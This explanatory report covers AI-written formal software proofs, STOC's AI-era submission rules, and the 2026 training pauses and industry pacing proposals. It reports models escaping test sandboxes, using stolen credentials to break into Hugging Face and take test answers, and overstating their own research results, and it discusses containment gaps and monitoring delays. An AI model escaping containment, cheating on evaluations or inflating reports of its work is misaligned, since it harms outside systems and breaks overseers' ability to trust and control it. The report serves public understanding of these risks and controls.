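In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if any crash it. Anthropic turned these tests into formal statements, Claude wrote the proofs, and the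 kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them. No fuzz test could try every input below the 64 MB limit, since the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Each proof concerns one entry point, the place where a test passes an input to the library. The 123 libraries have 239 proved entry points between them. The proof shows that the program will exit normally under these conditions:

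| What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Code that runs when the test calls this entry point | Code that the test never reaches |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (the program's own internal checks) | Wrong answers that trigger none of these |
| The version compiled for RISC-V processors | Versions for other processors |
| A single-threaded program with all its code built in | Errors that arise when several threads run at once or the program loads other code |
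| A mathematical model of the processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Mistakes in the model and faults in real hardware |

The comparison with seL4 is therefore uneven. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets a detailed specification, whereas most of the new proofs only rule out crashes and similar failures. The new proofs also needed little new specification, because people had already written the fuzz tests. This kind of guarantee clearly takes much less work than it used to, but that doesn't mean that Claude did 123 times as much work as the seL4 team in a few weeks.

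The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that during the work Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Users are protected only after they install the corrected version. Most laptops and servers use x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux, which the companies involved believe is the first of its kind to be published.

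Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to read. People can trust the proofs without reading them, but they have to trust the models of the processor and Linux. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing good specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells that expertise, so they have a stake in the claim, but Succinct had the same experience. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but points out that people use "formally verified" to mean many things, and that verified systems can still have bugs.

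Tests can help check a specification. Anthropic's project also included an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python should behave. Anthropic then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The two interpreters gave the same result 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases.

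Proofs like these could help people control AI agents by making the software around the agents more reliable. A developer can state precisely that a sandbox never lets an agent write outside one folder, and then try to prove it. But nobody knows how to state as precisely that an agent's plan won't harm anyone.

### Proofs that nobody understands

A machine-checked proof can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. This is enough for someone who only needs the result, such as a person relying on a cryptographic system. Mathematicians also want to know which ideas made the proof work and what questions to ask next. An author who doesn't understand a proof may not notice that the theorem is unimportant, or that its formal statement doesn't capture the intended claim.

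The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers feared a flood of submissions and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. They limited each author to five papers, made submissions public and required authors to give their names.

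Each submission also needs a video, usually 20 to 30 minutes long, in which an author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare their slides but not to give the presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The rule is meant to keep some human work that a proof checker would make unnecessary. An AI system might produce five papers in a day, but the author still has to learn each one well enough to explain it. The conference can insist on this because it exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another. A company that only needs a correct result has less reason to accept the delay.

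Submissions rose sharply despite the rules. STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had expected. Some of the growth may come from people who understand their work and use AI to produce more of it.

AI can make proofs easier to understand as well. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. The commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer says a colleague asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. Developers can also train models to produce work that people can follow in the first place. But a clearer explanation may introduce mistakes, so readers still need the formal proof to be sure of the result.

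### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a machine learning technique as good as one people had recently developed. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The AI systems had never seen it, but they could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

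OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Owen found in the full report for the research group Epoch AI that the models' write-ups overstated these results. People therefore could not rely on the models' own accounts. The test compared AI with only one human technique, so it provides little evidence of how often AI could make other discoveries.

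A program can measure how much a new technique improves a score, so even this task was partly checkable. But someone still has to judge whether the comparison was fair, whether the technique would work elsewhere and whether the write-up matches the experiments. Owen and Bye also had a human result for comparison. Exaggerated claims are harder to recognise when researchers work on an unanswered question, because no such result exists.

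In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects on society will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

Automatic checking probably helps create this gap. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can reward the right answers, so AI improves fastest where its work is also easiest to check. Developers also have much less reason to cut human review of proofs than of research plans, because a proof checker already does most of the checking.

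Many projects contain both kinds of work. Suppose that in the 100-hour job at the start of this section, half of the human review concerns proofs and half concerns open-ended judgments. If a checker takes over all of the proof review, the human share falls from 10% to 5% and the job runs 10.3 times faster than it originally did, up from 6.9. People then spend five hours on a job that takes less than ten. To go much faster, a developer has to cut those five hours of review, which no proof checker can replace.

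## The pauses of 2026 and the attempts to slow down together

Developers sometimes choose to delay their own work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training some of their most advanced models, and hundreds of their employees asked the US government to help develop ways for the whole industry to slow down.

The pauses followed tests in which models had entered real computer systems. During a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model found a previously unknown flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and take the test's answers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

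### What each company stopped

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the announcement |
| Anthropic, reported 2 September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
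| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until 1 October |

Right after the break-in, OpenAI had also stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let them resume one by one under stricter security rules, giving priority to safety research. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It would therefore slow Astra's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). During the two-week pause, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring to more of those environments.

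Anthropic paused some AI training after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model initially believed it was in a simulation and continued to believe this despite evidence that it was on the live internet, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

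The September halt was the broadest. An OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that blocks internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then all the other work in the table's last row. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume the work only after confirming the repair and testing the system further. OpenAI's safety argument had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed.

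### Why they stopped without waiting for rivals

In most of the race models, a developer that slows down alone loses more than it gains. These pauses are consistent with that, because each company was fixing a fault that threatened its own business. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and a government ban, so a short pause to prevent one can benefit the company even if no rival pauses. A long slowdown to let safety research catch up is harder to justify commercially, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

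Anthropic's pause also came about six months after it dropped its general promise to pause, so it could stop without a written commitment. The timing of the pauses is less reassuring. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon welcomed the summer pauses but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

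### The controls that stayed

OpenAI announced in October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the lasting measures:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for gaps.
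- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff write safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a model's risks are acceptable.
- A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, which may come late. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, an alert should go out within 30 minutes after the monitors detect worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. An agent that runs a command every five seconds could run 720 commands in that hour, compared with seven in 35 seconds. The job stops automatically, without this wait, if monitoring detects that a model has gained internet access, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表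 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Offline training is not a complete answer, because the agent that escaped in September was already meant to be offline. The safety cases are also at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Apart from OpenAI's monitoring, moving those engineers is the clearest sacrifice either company has disclosed, since they would otherwise have been improving products.

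### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its best models hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). There appear to be no public figures for the lost sales or the length of the delay. To estimate either, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI originally planned to release Astra.

Later releases show no obvious damage from the pauses. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level. The two companies known to have paused were sharing first place within seven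 weeks of the last halt.

But these scores could hardly have shown whether the pauses slowed the companies' progress. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's two-week pause and its 11-day halt add up to 25 days. If all progress had stopped for those 25 days, the company would have lost about one point, which is too little to notice when scores jump by several points with new models. Much of its work also continued. Comparing the two companies doesn't help either, because both had paused. A comparison with Google, which had announced no pause by early September, would also reflect differences in money, staff and methods.

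Government decisions also make it harder to tell whether a late release in 2026 reflected a company's own caution. During the summer, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic went public in November and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Companies of this size can evidently afford short pauses. A six-month halt might cost far more than twelve times as much as a two-week one, because customers who would wait for a slightly late model may leave for a clearly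 better one.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, before either company had announced its pause, employees of the leading developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on methods and institutions that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

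The statement's reason for asking is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. If the comparison is exact, promises alone won't work, because each company would gain by breaking its own. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more reason for hope, since firms in it can sustain restraint without penalties at intermediate levels of danger if they see each other's progress soon enough.

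In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A tally on the evening of publication found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

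Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement played down the danger. He doubted that more security and oversight would help once machines were rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was softer than the situation deserved but defended it because people with different views of the risk could sign it. However, the wording also let executives agree that the world should be able to slow down without agreeing on what would make them do it.

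### From the September proposals to the accord

On 4 September, the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the labs in a letter to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought coordinated action was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei published his own plan that month. Under it, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI said it would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and would argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

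The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, according to Martinez's *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (2026). The chip company Nvidia also joined. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

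President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Its value depends on what the auditors see and whether anyone acts on their findings. For example, if an outside auditor had found the gap in OpenAI's internet filter before 20 September, the company might have avoided an 11-day halt. That kind of check needs little enforcement because it can save a developer time, but making a company give up a lead takes much more.

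The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had already asked for something stronger than case-by-case decisions, namely "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to the general worry that safety holds back innovation by saying that companies earn trust through safety. His argument applies mainly to dangers that customers can see.

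### Is it legal to slow down together?

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because customers would get less for their money. An OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" named this as an obstacle at the time. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

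Antitrust law allows a company to slow down by itself or to obey a law that makes every company slow down. Other ways of slowing down together are legally uncertain. For instance, companies could each announce the same limit without negotiating it, but the subscribers object to this kind of public statement. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance could clarify which safety information companies may share. It would help less with an agreement to delay models, which is much closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent.

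The lawsuit reflects a wider suspicion that market leaders want a slowdown to protect their position. A slowdown would let them spend less on the race, and new rules might keep smaller companies out. Safety work does burden small companies more. The 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved to security are under 3% of its roughly 5,600 employees on LinkedIn, but they would be half the staff of a 300-person company.

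A limit on capability, by contrast, stops the leader first. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some test, a follower's scores 90, and nobody may exceed 100. The follower can then catch up, and the leader loses its advantage. Self-interest is therefore a less convincing explanation for a leader's support of such a limit, unless the leader expects the rules to impose costly requirements on everyone else.

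Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also describes how caution can help a company compete. When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He may be sincere about safety and still benefit from it commercially, but motives matter less if outsiders can check what a company does.

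### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

Nobody can verify a slowdown by watching product releases. In December, Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Two of the dates fall close to Anthropic's pause. They don't contradict the company's account, since a model can finish training before a pause or be ready after it. But a rival looking only at releases would have known about neither the models nor the pause.

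A common limit has to apply to something measurable. Computing power is an obvious candidate, because large data centres are hard to hide. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cap of 10²⁶ operations per model would not have affected them. As methods improve, a developer can build ever stronger models while staying under a fixed cap.

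Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. Averaging over many words gives the model's loss, and

**perplexity = e^(average loss)**

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3. Under Pachocki's proposal, each lab would commit not to go below an agreed level until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss curve, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

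Loss has the advantage that a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning turns the model into a capable agent. It can also help forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. Because loss is measured this early, it misses everything the model learns later. Two models with a perplexity of 3 could differ greatly in hacking ability if one had practised hacking through reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a complete pacing system would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit. A fair comparison would also require every lab to test its models on the same text and show that the models had not seen that text in training.

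Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three further measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last is the most direct measure of effort, since a lab that moves computing power from capability research to safety has slowed down, and an inspector could see the change in its records. But the lab has to classify each project honestly, and some work, such as making a model follow instructions, could count as either capability research or safety.

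Outside inspectors can check such claims, but rivalry between developers hinders them too. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, but readers still have to trust its judgement on the most important points.

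This might be enough for an agreement. A rival only needs to know whether Anthropic is keeping to the limit, and an inspector could answer that with a yes or no, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. The rival would still have to trust that the inspector is competent and independent, and that Anthropic has no hidden projects. METR also found that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so access does not guarantee a clear answer.

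The proposals became more specific in late 2026 but are still incomplete. In November, Amodei called for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier development. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would rise as safeguards improved. The first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or what a lab would have to do to pass, and competitors are most likely to disagree about those terms.

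### Washington and Beijing

The US government could solve the antitrust problem and enforce a common limit, but it has preferred voluntary action. The accord leaves room for later laws. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

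The summer's restrictions show that the US government can delay a model's release. They are a poor way to control the pace of AI development, because a company can keep training and using models internally while it waits for permission to release them. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours combining joint action by the labs with government measures that change the labs' incentives and help with monitoring. This fits the problem better than either alone, because the labs know what to measure and only a government can bind a company that refuses to join.

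The most serious argument against a long American slowdown is that China could take the lead. If American developers were eight months ahead, a complete two-week stop would use up about 6% of their lead. A one-year stop would put them four months behind, provided that Chinese developers kept up their pace. Chinese developers might slow down too, since they can learn from American models and publications, but nobody can count on that. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to go somewhat slower instead, using the lead that export controls protect.

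Others reply that China faces the same danger from AI that escapes control. Some experts therefore suggest an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with verifiable limits on both sides. Mowshowitz's commentary on the employees' statement includes the suggestion that the United States and China could begin without waiting for a global agreement. Verification would be harder than for missiles, because inspectors can count launchers by satellite but cannot see what a data centre is computing.

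So far the two governments have taken a much smaller step. In September, around a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China appears not to have committed to slowing down, and no Chinese company signed the accord. A hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, so it was probably the easiest thing to agree on. It could still be useful if a model from one country broke into systems in the other, since officials would otherwise have to work out whether the break-in was an accident or an attack.
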